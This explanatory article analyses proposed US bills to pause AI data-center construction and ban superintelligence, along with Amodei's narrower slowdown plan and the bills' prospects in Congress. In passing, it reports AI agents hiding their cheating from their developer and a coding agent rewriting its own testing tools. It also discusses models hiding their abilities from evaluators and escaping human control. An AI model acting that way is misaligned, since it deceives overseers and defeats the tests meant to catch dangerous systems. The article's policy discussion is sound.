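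Models do less well when compared with a good employee doing a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the important findings.

| Comparison | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | Beat humans in most domains |
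|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Probably yes | Possibly |
| Skilled professional in each field | Arguable | Probably not |
| Best expert in each field | Probably not | No |

The original definition could therefore have covered models that millions of people already use. If so, the bill would have banned existing products permanently, although Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for medicine. The later wording is much closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. But a court would still have to decide what counts as a domain, such as whether mathematics is one domain or twenty, and that could change which systems meet the definition.

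Ganglani, an engineer, concludes that no current model meets the definition in the bill as introduced, because the best ones still fail tasks a competent intern could do. The conclusion is probably right, but the reason is weak, because models' abilities are so uneven that one could fail some of an intern's tasks and still beat people in most domains.

The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that excelled at designing diseases might qualify even if it failed at everything else. Nobody can directly test the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer it from less dangerous abilities.

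For that purpose, the bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Current models could have some of these characteristics. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from the company, which is deception in the ordinary sense of the word. Ganglani notes that a coding agent's rewriting of its own testing tools could count as a weak form of self-improvement.

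Accounts differ on what would happen to such a system. Casar described the provision as a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. A broad list makes sense if the department supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, because officials would look early. But if showing one of these traits made a model illegal, the list would be broader than the definition of superintelligence.

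### What each bill restricts, and what it could miss

The Moratorium Act limits how much computing capacity companies can build, and the Superintelligence Act limits how they can use it.

| | Moratorium Act | Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Work on systems at or above 10^25 training operations; superintelligence, permanently |
| What could continue | Training and use of AI at existing sites | Construction, and work on models below the threshold |
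| What ends the pause | New laws, including one that expressly ends it | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Maximum penalty | None specified | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Action abroad | Ban on exporting AI hardware | International agreements, work with allies, export controls |

A great deal of AI training could continue under the Moratorium Act. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a 15 MW site with about 6,100 current GPUs would reach 10^25 operations in 19 days. A 1 GW campus of the same design would need about seven hours. A company could therefore train many advanced models in the data centers it already has, but the Superintelligence Act would stop this.

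The threshold of 10^25 is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that much computation. The pause would cover every leading developer and many smaller ones. Unless the department let them continue, it would also affect researchers trying to make large models safer, because some of their methods involve more training.

But a fixed threshold covers less as methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, after two years a developer who stayed just under 10^25 operations could build a model that would need nearly 10^27 with today's methods. The gain would be smaller if finding better methods requires big experiments, since the pause would stop those. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold or replace it with tests of what a model can do.

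Officials would also have to know who was training which models, but a training run looks much like any other heavy computing. The department would need data center operators' records and probably inspections. The Moratorium Act's quarterly reports would be little help because they leave out compute.

Neither bill would do much about jobs in the short run. Companies could presumably keep selling the models they had already released, which many employers have barely begun to use. A pause on advanced AI would also do nothing about electricity bills, since developers could keep building data centers to run existing models for more customers.

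If Congress passed both bills, the new department's approval process would largely satisfy the Moratorium Act's first condition, federal approval of AI products. Construction would still have to wait for the other laws the act requires.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Several AI company employees endorsed the Superintelligence Act, according to Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and did not want anyone to take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

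Others have given similar warnings without supporting a ban. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had already quoted Elon Musk as saying in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Musk's companies kept building very large data centers.

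Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, mentions warnings from more than 1,000 scientists and links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI that automates AI research. They asked for the means to slow down, which does not show that they want the pause in Sanders's bill.

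These warnings carry weight because the people giving them know the technology and often stand to profit from its success, but they are less useful for estimating the size of the danger. People who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and a few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think. As with the job forecasts, some of the talk may be meant to impress investors, though this explains a chief executive's remarks better than an engineer's call to ban their employer's main project.

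Some groups that share Sanders's fear think the bill is too blunt. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. A public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which Hinton signed, also called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but one that could end once scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The ban in Sanders's bill is permanent, so Congress would have to repeal or amend it to allow superintelligence, even if researchers learned how to control it.

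### Amodei's narrower slowdown

In September, Amodei, one of the three executives Sanders had written to, called for a slowdown. In November, he explained how it could work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law requiring the leading companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

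The wait addresses the possibility that AI could speed up AI research so much that each generation arrives before anyone has understood the last. According to METR's latest figures, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 110 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is about half to four-fifths of one doubling. That could give evaluators useful time, but a new federal department would probably need a year or more.

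Amodei opposes a general pause. Under his plan, development would continue unless someone found a reason to stop a particular project, whereas Sanders would stop development until a regulator allowed it to resume. The choice between them depends largely on how well tests can identify dangerous models. If evaluators can recognize a dangerous model before it does harm, Amodei's approach prevents most of the danger while delaying much less development. But if models can hide their abilities, evaluators might approve the systems that most needed stopping.

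His plan also suits his company, Anthropic, which already does much of what the law would require. David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sanders's pause is less open to that charge, since it would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. But his charters could later protect the companies that received them first.

### The "national emergency" speech

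On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency" and called on Congress to act at once, Gioino reports. He listed AI's threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, but spent much of the speech on human survival. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people and saw "a real possibility that AI could escape human control". According to press accounts, he had talked mainly about workers and billionaires at Stanford in February.

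Sanders admitted that he was not an expert and relied on people who were. The prepared remarks that Curi saw cite Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, on the risk of extinction, along with Amodei, Musk, Wang and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry."

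That reasoning works if a pause would do little harm compared with the disaster it might prevent. Even a small chance of extinction would justify a harmful delay, provided the delay reduced that chance. A critic could reply that a delay would also hurt people, such as patients who would have benefited from medicines that AI helped discover, and that a pause in one country might only change who builds the dangerous system. Safety therefore requires more than a pause in the United States, which is presumably why the bill would make international agreements part of American policy.

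Sanders compared AI with unsafe toys and restaurant food that makes customers ill. Governments usually deal with those after someone has been hurt, and no AI has yet done harm on the scale he fears. Medicines would have been a better comparison, because new drugs must wait for approval, as advanced AI would under his bill.

He also pointed to recent outages that had disrupted banks, air travel, email and a communications system at the National Security Agency. He said they might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". According to Giella, the Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks, and the president was not worried about them. The outages show how much people depend on a few computer systems, but they are weak evidence that AI is escaping control. Even if AI tools had helped cause them, people could have been using those tools deliberately.

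Sanders's declaration had no legal effect. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can formally declare a national emergency, and the Senate did not vote on anything after the speech. Even a presidential declaration would not have imposed a pause by itself. It lets a president use emergency powers that Congress has already written into other laws, none of which were designed to stop AI research. Sanders said "in my view", so he was probably expressing urgency, not claiming a power he lacked.

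Sanders said that the public had sent "an unmistakable message" in the midterm votes against data centers. Those votes were about construction in particular towns, so they are much stronger evidence of support for limiting data centers than for banning superintelligence.

### Prospects from January 2027

Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Sanders plans to reintroduce the Superintelligence Act, which has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. The idea is gaining some support among progressives. Curi says Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

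Democratic control of both chambers will help, because the party's leaders will choose which bills get a vote. Sanders will probably become chair of the HELP Committee, where he could question AI companies about layoffs, children's use of chatbots and medical AI. Hearings could produce missing evidence, such as how many workers companies have replaced. But neither of his bills is before the committee, and a new department to regulate AI is unlikely to fall mainly within its jurisdiction.

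In the Senate, both bills would probably go back to the Commerce Committee. Its senior Democrat has been Maria Cantwell of Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, so Sanders may have to persuade a chair who has good reason to be cautious. In the House, the Moratorium Act's prospects depend heavily on Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee and wants to try milder rules first.

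The 60-vote rule is a bigger obstacle. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 Senate seats before the midterms and would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60, more than either party has gained in one election since 1958. Sanders will therefore need Republican votes. Hawley has called for a moratorium on data centers, and Bannon's presence at the September conference suggests that some conservatives outside Congress share Sanders's fear of superintelligence. But a few Republican votes would still leave him short, particularly as Democratic leaders have not endorsed either bill.

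Trump could then veto whatever passed. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he is very unlikely to sign a law that bans Americans from building it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds, neither bill has a realistic chance of becoming law before his term ends in January 2029.

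Smaller measures are more likely to pass. Democrats could attach requirements for outside testing and reports on AI incidents, or rules on data centers' electricity costs, to a budget or defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Amodei's proposals would give them a version that some of the industry already supports. A serious accident could also change what Congress is willing to pass, as accidents have in aviation and medicine. Otherwise, both of Sanders's bills will matter mainly as positions for the 2028 presidential candidates to adopt or reject.
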